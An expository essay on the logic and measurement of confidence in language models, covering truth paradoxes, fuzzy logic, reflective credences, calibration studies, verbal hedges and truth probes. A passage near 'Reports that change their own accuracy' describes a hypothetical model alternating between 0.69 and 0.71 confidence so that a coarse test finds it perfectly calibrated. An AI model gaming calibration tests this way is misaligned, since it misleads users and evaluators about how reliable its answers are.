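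Wording may account for some of the rest. "Not A" and "B or C" describe the same event in these items, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on "not". The study did not test harmless rewordings, which would show how much of the error comes from logic. Stronger models may also do better on "not". Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's answers fit the rule almost perfectly.

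"And" is harder to test, because the probabilities of A and B only narrow the probability of "A and B" to a range. Calculating it exactly also requires the probability of B if A is true, since P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A). *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on a more general rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a source is careful with probability 0.6, and a claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it isn't. The claim's probability should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate prompt and compared the model's direct answer for the claim with the value calculated from its other answers.

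Some of the claims were conjunctions, which are true only if all their parts are true. If the model first considers whether part A is true, the second term of the sum is zero, because the conjunction can't be true when A is false. The sum then reduces to the multiplication rule for "and".

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with direct answers that differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points across all questions. All seven models were nearly consistent on artificial problems whose prompts gave every number and left only the calculation. The largest mismatches came from conjunctions whose prompts described the evidence in words such as "usually". Potash measured these mismatches in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. On these conjunctions, Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.80 and Gemini 3.8 Flash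 0.64. Vague evidence was not the main difficulty, because the same two models averaged only 0.11 and 0.075 on questions that also used words but asked which of three faults a machine had.

The models had different biases on claims joined by "and". On at least some conjunctions, Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave direct answers that were too high to be consistent with their other answers, as people do when they judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Gemini's direct answers were too low. A fixed correction for conjunctions would therefore improve some models' answers and worsen others'.

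Rewording the question and asking again removes some of the inconsistency. For GLM 5.3, the mismatches mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini had the same average mismatch, but more of it persisted under every wording. Longer reasoning was not associated with more consistent answers. The two best models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok 4.7 used about 7,200 and was less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

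In all seven models, when the probability given directly for a compound claim was far from the one calculated from its parts, the direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the two nearly agreed. Part of this is unavoidable, since two very different numbers can't both be close to the right one, but a user can still treat a large mismatch as a warning without knowing the right answer. Which number to prefer depends on the model. In Gemini's worst mismatches, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

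## Reports that refer to themselves

Some claims are about the model's own reports, such as "The model's answer to this very question is wrong" or "I am less than 50% confident in this sentence". Unlike a claim about when a bridge opened, these claims can be true or false depending on what the model reports, so there may be no accurate report for it to make.

### The Liar and Tarski's theorem

Suppose a system keeps a numbered log of its answers and can comment on them. "Entry 12 is false" is an ordinary correction unless it is entry 12, in which case it is the Liar sentence. Two entries can also produce the paradox together. If entry 20 is "Entry 21 is false" and entry 21 is "Entry 20 is true", neither can be true or false without contradiction, but a filter that checks each entry separately would not detect the problem.

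Removing the log would not prevent self-reference if the system can do arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence a number, so that statements about sentences become statements about numbers. By the diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that the language can express, some sentence is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

In 1933 Alfred Tarski proved that no language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences. A definition of truth should satisfy the T-schema, which makes "'Snow is white' is true" equivalent to "Snow is white", and likewise for every other sentence. Suppose such a language has a word "true" that obeys the T-schema. It can then also express "not true", so by the diagonal lemma it has a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not true". By the T-schema, L is also equivalent to "L is true". So L is true if and only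 if it isn't, which is a contradiction in classical logic.

Tarski concluded that defining truth for a language always requires a richer language, defining truth for that language requires a still richer one, and so on. Many logicians find this unsatisfying, because English speakers can ask "Is that true?" about any English sentence.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that the theorem also limits credences. Suppose a system had credence 1 in every truth of arithmetic and 0 in every falsehood, and a formula of arithmetic could describe these credences. Then "The credence in sentence x is above ½" would define truth for arithmetic, which is impossible. Formulas of arithmetic can describe whatever a computer program calculates, so no program can have such credences.

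### The Liar's value in each model

The Liar must have the same value as its own negation. Whether any value meets this condition depends on the model:

| Model | Condition | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Two truth values | x is the opposite of x | None |
| Łukasiewicz logic | x = 1 − x | ½ |
| Boolean algebra | x = −x | None, if 0 and 1 differ |
| Belnap–Dunn logic | "Not" leaves x unchanged | "Neither" or "both" |

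A value of 0.5 works for L as a degree of truth but not as a credence. The equation P(L) = 1 − P(L) also gives 0.5, but the probability axioms assume classical logic. If L is equivalent to not-L, then L is also equivalent to the contradiction "L and not-L", whose probability is 0.

Extra Boolean values don't help either. If x = −x, then x equals both x ⊓ −x, which is 0, and x ⊔ −x, which is 1, so the algebra has only one value.

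In a 2024 book, Akiba nevertheless offers a Boolean solution to the Liar that keeps classical logic and gives the problematic sentences intermediate values. Any such solution must give up the T-schema for the Liar sentence. If L is the sentence "L is not true" and has the value b, then "L is true" must have the value −b. The T-schema says that L is equivalent to "L is true", and this claim has the value 0, so it is completely false.

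Treating "true" as a vague word like "tall" could make this less strange. L counts as true on some ways of making the word precise, called precisifications, and on those L is wrong. The value of L is the set of remaining precisifications, where L is right because it doesn't count as true. All the classical laws hold, but on every precisification the system must either assert L and deny that L is true, or deny L and assert that it is true. This is awkward for a system whose users expect it to stand by its own statements.

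### Why a third value is not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains why calling the Liar "neither true nor false" is not enough. A slightly different sentence, "This sentence is not true", still causes trouble. If it is neither true nor false, then it is not true. That is what it says, so it seems to be true after all.

The same thing happens in Łukasiewicz logic with the values 0, ½ and 1. A sentence can say of itself that it is neither true nor half-true. If its value is 1 or ½, it is completely false, and if its value is 0, it is completely true. Adding a fourth value gives this sentence a consistent value but allows a new paradox. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay by Abram Demski and a co-author, argues that new paradoxes arise with any finite number of values, and that using the whole interval from 0 to 1 solves the problem.

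The strong "or" gives a simple way to write these sentences. If a sentence joins k copies of itself with the strong "or" and negates the result, its value x must satisfy x = 1 − min(1, kx), and the only solution is x = 1/(k + 1).

| Available values | Copies | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 0, ½, 1 | 2 | ⅓ |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 | 3 | ¼ |

Each set of values lacks the one that its sentence needs, but the full interval contains them all.

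A general theorem guarantees that every such sentence has a consistent truth value in the interval. If a sentence refers to its own truth value x, Łukasiewicz's rules turn x into a new value f(x), and x is consistent if f(x) = x. This happens where the graph of f, drawn in a square, meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph can't be below the diagonal at x = 0 or above it at x = 1, so if f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

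Several sentences can also refer to one another. For three sentences, the possible values fill a cube, and the rules map each point of the cube to a point in the cube. If the rules are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one point stays where it is. The same holds for any finite number of sentences. All of Łukasiewicz's connectives are continuous, since they only add, subtract, and take the larger or smaller of two numbers.

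This is a further reason to prefer Łukasiewicz's conditional to the Gödel and product versions. In both of those logics, "not A" means "If A, then something false", which has value 1 when A has value 0, and value 0 otherwise. Because of this jump from 1 to 0, the Liar can't be given a value in either logic.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique solution. "This sentence is true" gives the equation x = x, which every value satisfies. If a model's output rates such a sentence 80% true, nothing in the sentence or the world makes that rating better or worse than 20%.

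#### The price of continuity

The sentence "My value is below 1" has no consistent value if it must be either completely true or completely false. A value of 1 would make it completely false, and any lower value would make it completely true. Łukasiewicz's connectives can't form this sentence, and the theory remains consistent only if we don't add an operator that can. Some fuzzy logics of probability use such an operator to state exact thresholds. Combining it with a truth predicate for the whole language would bring back the paradox.

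Defenders reply that "true" is vague, so nobody can separate absolute truth from what is very close to it. The numbers only model this vague ordering. The language can still approximate a sharp statement as closely as anyone likes. For example, with 99 copies in the construction above, the sentence nearly means "My value is 0", and its consistent value is 0.01.

This reply doesn't seem fully satisfying. Anyone who explains the theory uses the phrase "value below 1" and seems to know what it means. If that explanation belongs to a richer language than the one it describes, the theory again needs Tarski's series of ever richer languages.

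### Sentences with "all" and "some"

The philosopher Hartry Field, in a passage quoted in *Infinitesimally False*, called the theory with Łukasiewicz's continuous values "in some ways the most successful" of those he had considered. One reason is that "A" and "A is true" always have the same value, so either can replace the other in any sentence. Another is that the logic has a reasonable "if", which makes every instance of the T-schema completely true. But his praise applies only to a language without the quantifiers "all" and "some".

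Greg Restall found a sentence, A, that shows the difficulty. A is the sentence "For some n, Aₙ is not true", where Aₙ is n copies of A joined by the strong "and".

- If A has the value 1, so does every Aₙ. A then says something completely false, so its value should be 0.
- If A has a value below 1, each further copy lowers the total by the same amount until it reaches 0. At 0.99, for example, A₁₀₀ has the value 0. A then says something completely true, so its value should be 1.

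A therefore has no consistent value. It amounts to "My value is below 1", the sentence that the continuous connectives could not form. For each number of copies n, the graph is continuous, but it gets steeper as n grows. "Some n" combines infinitely many of these graphs, and the result has a jump.

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, showed that arithmetic in this logic can still have a truth predicate that obeys the T-schema, but that the resulting theory is omega-inconsistent. It proves A₁, A₂, A₃ and every later sentence in the series, and also proves that one of them isn't true. No finite proof leads to a contradiction, but the theory can't be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, kept arithmetic two-valued and let only "is true" take more values, and the resulting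 theory is also omega-inconsistent.

The theory can be true only in a number system that contains infinitely large numbers. Since numbers stand for sentences, its truth predicate applies to things that are not real sentences. Critics see this as a good reason to reject the theory as an account of truth.

Field's repair was a more complicated logic with a new conditional. It keeps the rule that "A" and "A is true" are interchangeable, and it treats truth as vague. He also introduced increasingly strong expressions, such as "definitely true" and "definitely definitely true", none of which amounts to a sharp "absolutely true". Łukasiewicz logic can illustrate the idea if "definitely A" means A joined to itself by the strong "and". With each added "definitely", a value of 0.9 falls to 0.8, then 0.6, 0.2 and finally 0.

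*Infinitesimally False* proposes keeping Łukasiewicz's rules and adding more values. If Restall's sentence covers only n from 1 to 99, it has the consistent value 0.99, because A₉₉ then has the value 0.01. With a limit of N, the value is 1 − 1/(N + 1). The essay takes N to be an infinitely large number from nonstandard analysis, which includes infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. The sentence then falls short of complete truth by an infinitely small amount. The drawback is that "all" covers only numbers up to N, so the theory is no longer ordinary arithmetic. The essay concedes that the result may be only another series of theories, each of which can define truth for the smaller ones but not for itself.

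This problem matters less for a system that comments on a log of its own answers than for a theory of truth, because the log is finite. The value of "All my answers today were true" is the smallest of finitely many values, and taking that minimum is a continuous operation. But a sharp threshold can cause trouble even with a single sentence.

### "I am less than 50% confident in this sentence"

Let G be the sentence "The system's credence in G is below 0.5", and suppose that the system has an exact credence in G and can read it off. Then no credence in G is stable. If the credence is below 0.5, G is true, so the system should raise its credence to 1. If the credence is 0.5 or more, G is false, so the system should lower it to 0.

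Unlike the Liar, G always has an ordinary truth value. It is true if the system's credence in G is 0.3, for example, and false if that credence is 0.8. An outside observer who knows the credence can therefore score its accuracy. The lowest possible Brier penalty is 0.25, at a credence of exactly 0.5, where G is false. The observer can be certain that G is false, but the system can't, because its credence would then be 0 and G would be true.

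In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way for a system to have credences about its own credences without contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The language has a symbol P for the system's own credences, and these obey an approximate reflection principle:

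If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Here a and b can be any fractions. If the system has credence 0.7 in A, it is certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But it need not be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

The principle forces the credence in G, the sentence "My credence in G is below 0.5", to be 0.5. If it were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that and would reject G. At 0.5, the system is certain that its credence is extremely close to 0.5, but it can be unsure whether the credence is slightly below. It can therefore give G a credence of 0.5.

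The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that allow a range of results. For G, a credence below 0.5 requires 1, a credence above 0.5 requires 0, and a credence of exactly 0.5 allows anything from 0 to 1. On a graph, this range is a vertical line that fills the jump and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. The theorem guarantees that suitable credences exist for the whole language but doesn't show how to compute them.

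In *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, Campbell-Moore instead looks for indeterminate credences that do not undermine themselves. A simple example for G is a state undecided between 0 and 1. If the credence is 0, G is true and the credence should be 1. If it is 1, G is false and the credence should be 0. Revising both values therefore gives the same pair, so the state does not undermine itself. But a user who learns that the credence might be either 0 or 1 learns very little about G.

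#### What logical induction adds

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical statements, including statements about its own credences, and revises them every day. It treats each credence as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Simple programs trade these shares, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount.

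For each day n, consider the sentence "On day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the prices of these sentences stayed clearly below 0.5, the sentences would keep turning out true, and a trader could profit by buying. If they stayed clearly above, a trader could profit by selling. It has been <br>

proved that the prices converge to 0.5. They end up so close to it that no trader can reliably tell which side they are on.

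*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of a claim that one's confidence in the claim itself will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Someone who grows more confident that the claim will be true has a reason to expect it to be false, and someone who grows less confident has a reason to expect it to be true. Their confidence therefore moves up and down until it settles very near 80%.

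This works because the traders aren't allowed to use sharp thresholds either. A trader can't buy a full share whenever the price is below 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The amount it buys has to change gradually over some small range of prices, and this continuity guarantees that there are prices at which the trades balance.

The algorithm is also calibrated in the long run. Among statements to which it gives a probability of about 80%, the share that are true approaches 80%, provided that the share converges. If it converges for the sentences that say their own probability is below 0.5, about half of them are true, so the algorithm gives them a probability just below 0.5 about half the time. There is no limit on how long convergence may take, so this result doesn't guarantee calibration in a system's first thousand reports.

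Demski points out in *Market Logic I* that logical induction obeys classical logic only because its designers built in that assumption. In a market without it, betting against a share with price x means setting aside 1 − x, which matches Łukasiewicz's rule for "not". In *Market Truth* he adds a truth predicate to such a market. Consistent prices exist because only finitely many sentences are for sale on any day, but he is unsure whether he endorses the resulting theory of truth.

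### Reports that change their own accuracy

A report can affect its own accuracy without mentioning itself, if people act on it. Suppose that a model's answers are right 50% of the time as written, and that users who check an answer end up with a right one 90% of the time. If the model states confidence c, a share 1 − c of users check. The accuracy of the final answers is then

0.5c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.4c.

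A report of 0.9 leads to an accuracy of only 0.54, because few users check. A report of 0.54 leads to an accuracy of 0.684. The only calibrated report satisfies c = 0.9 − 0.4c, which gives c = 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64.

A developer could find this number by repeatedly measuring the accuracy and using it as the next report. Starting from 0.9, the reports would be 0.54, 0.684, 0.626 and 0.649, approaching 0.643. This method can fail if users react more strongly. If unchecked answers were always wrong and checked ones always right, the accuracy would be 1 − c, and the calibrated report would solve the Liar's equation, c = 1 − c. The solution is 0.5, but a developer who started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

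The Brier score also no longer rewards exact calibration. With an accuracy of 0.9 − 0.4c, the expected penalty is 0.9 − 2.2c + 1.8c², which is lowest at a report of about 0.61, where accuracy is about 0.66. The score is strictly proper only when the report can't influence the outcome, and here a slightly lower report raises accuracy by making more users check. A developer who rewarded only the accuracy of the final answers would create a much stronger incentive to understate confidence, since a report of 0 makes everyone check and raises accuracy to 0.9.

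Now suppose that a company's software sends an answer to a human reviewer only if c is below 0.7. Accuracy is then 0.9 for any report below 0.7 and 0.5 for any other report, so no report matches the accuracy it leads to. A calibrated report is therefore impossible, even with complete information about the model and the reviewers. The graph of accuracy against c jumps across the diagonal, as it does for G.

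Making the rule gradual restores a solution. If the chance of a review falls steadily from 1 at a confidence of 0.65 to 0 at 0.75, half the answers with a confidence of 0.7 go to a reviewer, and the accuracy of all answers at that confidence is 0.7. A large group of users with different personal thresholds would have a similar effect.

If the company keeps the sharp rule, the model could alternate between reporting 0.69 and 0.71. Its average report and its overall accuracy would both be 0.70, so a tester who grouped all reports from 0.65 to 0.75 would find the model perfectly calibrated. But the answers marked 0.69 would be right 90% of the time and those marked 0.71 only 50% of the time, so a user would do better to trust the answers with the lower number.

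A better solution is for the system to report two probabilities: "This answer has a 50% chance of being right as it stands, and 90% if you check it." This report is accurate whatever the user does next, because neither number depends on how many people check. To test the first number, the company would have to grade a random sample of answers before anyone corrected them.

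## What models' confidence reports measure

A report such as "70%" could mean any of the things the formal models describe. The right interpretation for a language model depends partly on how someone obtains the number, because different methods often give different numbers for the same answer.

### Three ways to get a number

Suppose a model has answered that a bridge opened in 1932. Researchers have three common ways to find out how confident it is:

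- They ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and record the number it states.
- They ask whether the answer is true or false, and calculate the share that "True" has of the two outputs' combined probability, known as P(True).
- They ask the original question many times, and record the share of answers that give 1932.

The stated number is a report, and it is evidence of the model's credence only if the model can detect that credence and put it into words accurately. P(True) measures how strongly the model leans towards one of two words after a particular prompt, so it is also a kind of self-report. Agreement among repeated answers measures the model's behaviour. As Matta and colleagues point out, it equals credence only if the model gives each answer at a rate that matches its credence in that answer. This is a strong assumption, because changing the temperature, which controls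 how random the output is, changes the agreement without giving the model any new information about the bridge.

P(True) also treats every question as two-valued. In the earlier example, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.42 and "False" 0.18, so P(True) is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. This ignores the remaining 0.40, which belongs to other replies, such as "It depends". Probabilities of 0.042 and 0.018 would also give 0.7, although the model would then say something else 94% of the time. This matters little in the bridge example, but for a man of 1.75 m who may or may not be tall, or for Ana, who never smoked and so can't have stopped, the best reply may be among those ignored. So a P(True) of 0.5 for "He is tall" isn't evidence that the model treats the claim as simply true or false, because the tester built that assumption into the measure.

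Agreement allows any number of answers, but an ambiguous question can lower it just as ignorance does. If a bridge's footpath opened in December 1932 and its roadway in March 1933, a model that has both dates may, when asked what year the bridge opened, answer "1932" half the time and "1933" the other half. The agreement is then 0.5, the same as for a model guessing between two years.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

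Studies of calibration mostly use two scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. To calculate the first, expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model always states 90% and is right 60% of the time, the error is 0.3. The second score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and 1 if every right answer received a higher confidence than every wrong one.

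The results for models of late 2026 depend heavily on the task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could name the person who wrote a text, using stories, papers, Reddit comments and public peer reviews:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% |
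| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

Fable 5.2 was underconfident, and only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. The rate was about ten times as high for the two Gemini models. All the models except DeepSeek reported low confidence on a task where they usually failed, which contradicts the common claim that language models are confident about everything.

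The numbers were much higher on a more ordinary task, finding answers in supplied evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In the easier of two conditions, these answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 82.9% were right. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in the same band, with 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. When the evidence was buried, its accuracy in that band fell to 88.9%, while its confidence hardly changed. Fable was also less accurate than its confidence implied when it reported 80 to 89%, with only 30 of 46 such answers (65%) right across both conditions.

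In a third task, models had to pick out which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found almost no relation between stated confidence and success. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Each model's confidence mostly stayed near its own average, which was 68%, 62% and 88% respectively. A user who compared the models by their confidence would have learned how confident each one usually was, but almost nothing about the texts. The task is narrow, though, and the texts may have contained few usable clues.

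Before attempting a problem, models can also forecast whether they will solve it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that a settled conjecture had a higher forecast than an unsettled one about 71% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, even though the model had already excluded the problems it considered unpromising.

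The same family was underconfident about authors, accurate about documents and nearly uninformative about age, so no single calibration figure can describe a model. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case, in which we keep only the questions that a model gets wrong. Any confidence above zero is then too high, however well calibrated the model was on the full set.

### Whether the measures agree

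Matta and colleagues compared the three measures on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, by sampling 16 answers to each of 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.825, while stated confidence and P(True) both scored below 0.6. Agreement was also much better calibrated. On a variant of the usual calibration score, its error was 0.251, compared with 0.778 for stated confidence and 0.700 for P(True). Nearly all the stated confidence and P(True) values were close to 0 or 1.

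In the same experiment, the stated confidences fit the probability model poorly. Different answers to one question exclude one another, so the confidences in them should add up to 1, but the totals were off by 5.06 on average. This is possible only if the model is nearly certain of several incompatible answers when asked about each one separately. Degrees of truth don't explain this, because "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1935" can't both be almost completely true. Belnap's value "both" describes the pattern better, since the model affirms each answer when asked about it and also affirms answers that exclude it. But the model may just be agreeing with the prompt, as it may be when separately prompted to verify and refute a claim.

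When confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, the confidences always sum to 1, because each answer belongs to exactly one group and a group's confidence is its share of the samples. Boolean values obey the classical laws for the same reason. The method guarantees this total, so it doesn't show that the model's beliefs are coherent. When Matta and colleagues compared different questions, they found incoherence in the agreement measure too. Rewording a question changed agreement by an average of 0.163. Stated confidence changed far less, but only because it was nearly always at the top of the scale.

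Measures of a model's confidence can diverge during a conversation even when they start close together. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions and then sent one of four follow-up messages, which asked again, agreed with the answer, proposed a wrong answer or supplied the right one. Stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed level or rose. The average probability of the words in the model's answer often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer, and then it fell by 0.26 on average and by 0.85 when the model gave up a right answer. A single message could therefore make stated confidence look better calibrated and word probability look worse calibrated, while leaving P(True) nearly unchanged.

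Tran concludes that the measures can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That is slightly too strong, because two faulty thermometers can disagree even though both respond to temperature. The disagreement does show that a result for one measure is weak evidence about another. The particular changes may also be specific to Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, since Tran found the fall in stated confidence mostly in that model.

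Tran's results also show the main weakness of agreement, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Of 81 wrong answers that survived one request to answer again, further requests corrected two and a fresh conversation corrected none. Agreement would have been high for many of these errors. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95% of the 81 errors, depending on the wording. When Tran offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% of the right answers it had kept, so abstaining was only a rough sign that it didn't know the answer.

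### Whether "probably" has a stable value

Most users never ask for a percentage and see only words such as "probably" and "I think". Researchers have to turn these words into numbers before they can score them. Tao, Yeh and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences from paid annotators for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), and trained a small program to predict the ratings. The program's typical error on test sentences was about 7 points out of 100.

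That figure makes hedges look more precise than they are. The researchers kept only the 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings that were close to the average of their most reliable annotators. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, but others may have reflected real disagreement. The researchers accept that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

They then used the program to score models' answers to SimpleQA questions. In the table, each cell gives the calibration error followed by the AUROC:

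| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48, 0.76 | 0.34, 0.81 | 0.29, 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54, 0.62 | 0.20, 0.82 | 0.49, 0.49 |

An instruction to hedge made Claude's wording quite informative, but its percentages were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Neither format is therefore the definitive measure of a model's uncertainty, and a tester who tried only one would have ranked these two models wrongly.

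An earlier comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and found hedges better calibrated than stated numbers or word probabilities. The prompt asked every model for hedged language, so the result is weak evidence of what a model does when a user simply asks a question. The result also overstates the calibration of the smallest models, which often ignored the instructions. The judging model scored such replies as uncertain, and because they were usually wrong, the scores looked well calibrated.

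A model might still use hedges according to its own scale. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that the model repeats 80% of the time, a user could learn what the word means for that model. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the average consistency of the model's answers containing it, then used that average to predict the consistency of other answers with the same hedge.

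Within one dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16. Applying the value from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Its hedges tended to go with more consistent answers on datasets where it was more accurate, so someone who learned the meaning of its "probably" from easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to do better, since its error rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but its hedges differed very little from one another, with a spread of about 8% of their average value. If "possibly" and "very likely" accompany equally consistent answers, each has a stable value, but readers can't use them to tell which answers are more consistent. Similarly, a model can achieve perfect calibration by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

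The ranking of hedges was more stable across datasets than their values, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as a hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether these models hedge at all is more informative than which hedge they choose. Larger models did seem to use several distinct levels of uncertainty, but within a narrow range. A few coarse levels describe such reports better than a precise number, and a listener has no good reason to read "likely" as 0.65 and "quite likely" as 0.75.

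### Training models to hedge faithfully

Researchers call a hedge faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge faithfully. They sampled ten answers to each question, scored each answer by the share of the others that did not contradict it, and rewrote the answer with a hedge to match its score. An answer scoring 0.6 got "likely", one scoring 0.85 got "very likely", and one scoring above 0.9 got "certain". They took the hedges from research on how people interpret such words. They then trained the models on the rewritten answers, so that the models could produce hedged answers without sampling ten first.

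An answer's score is 1 minus the distance between the hedge's value and the model's consistency. If "certain" has a value of 1 and the model's consistency is 0.3, the answer scores 0.3. The model's overall score is the average across equally weighted bands of consistency, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and training raised them to between 0.71 and 0.79. For the largest model, the gain carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The trained model sometimes gave replies that would sound odd from a person. For example, when asked who directed a film, it answered that it was "unlikely" that a certain man had directed it. This is still more useful than naming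 him without qualification, because the user learns that the model has no good candidate.

However, a hedge can be faithful to a model's repeated answers without being accurate. A model that gives the wrong year ten times out of ten would learn from this method to call it "certain". Tao, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a similar way on 200 questions from SimpleQA. On the easier NQ-Open questions, the calibration error of its hedges fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the remaining SimpleQA questions, the error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. One likely reason is that the training target was itself poor on these questions, since a confidence measure based on agreement among the model's answers had an error of 0.49.

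The training doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A preregistered attempt failed to train one of them, Gemma 3 4B, to state how consistent its answers are, and the method worked only after a change devised once the results were known.

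### Probes that allow a third value

Researchers can look for signs of truth and falsity in a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. To do this, they can use a probe, which is a small classifier trained on that activity. Most such probes have two labels, true and false, and calculate a single score that is high for true statements and low for false ones.

In a simplified example of how such a probe can go wrong, two quantities describe the model's activity. The first is near 1 for true statements and near −1 for false ones. The second is near 0 for familiar subjects and near 3 for unfamiliar ones. A probe trained only on statements about familiar subjects can separate true from false using the first quantity alone. If it ignores the second, it will label a statement about an unfamiliar city with the values 0.8 and 3 "true" with high confidence, even though the 3 indicates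 that the subject is unfamiliar.

Converting a probe's score to a number between 0 and 1 leaves it ambiguous. A score of 0.5 may mean that the model has no evidence either way, or only that the probe can't read the model's activity.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, plus statements about things they had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They let the two-valued probes abstain by counting a statement as "neither" unless the probe gave exactly one label at a chosen level of reliability. The probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Asking the models directly also worked poorly, because they tended to overuse one label. Qwen-2.5-14B,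 for example, answered "false" too often.

Their own probe combines three classifiers, one each for true, false and neither, and examines every word of a statement instead of only the last. It classified statements more accurately and transferred better to subjects outside its training data. The directions in the model's activity that marked truth and falsity were not exact opposites. This is closer to Belnap's approach, which treats evidence for a claim and evidence against it separately, than to a single scale from false to true. But the experiment included no claims with conflicting evidence, so it can't show whether the models have anything like his fourth value, "both".

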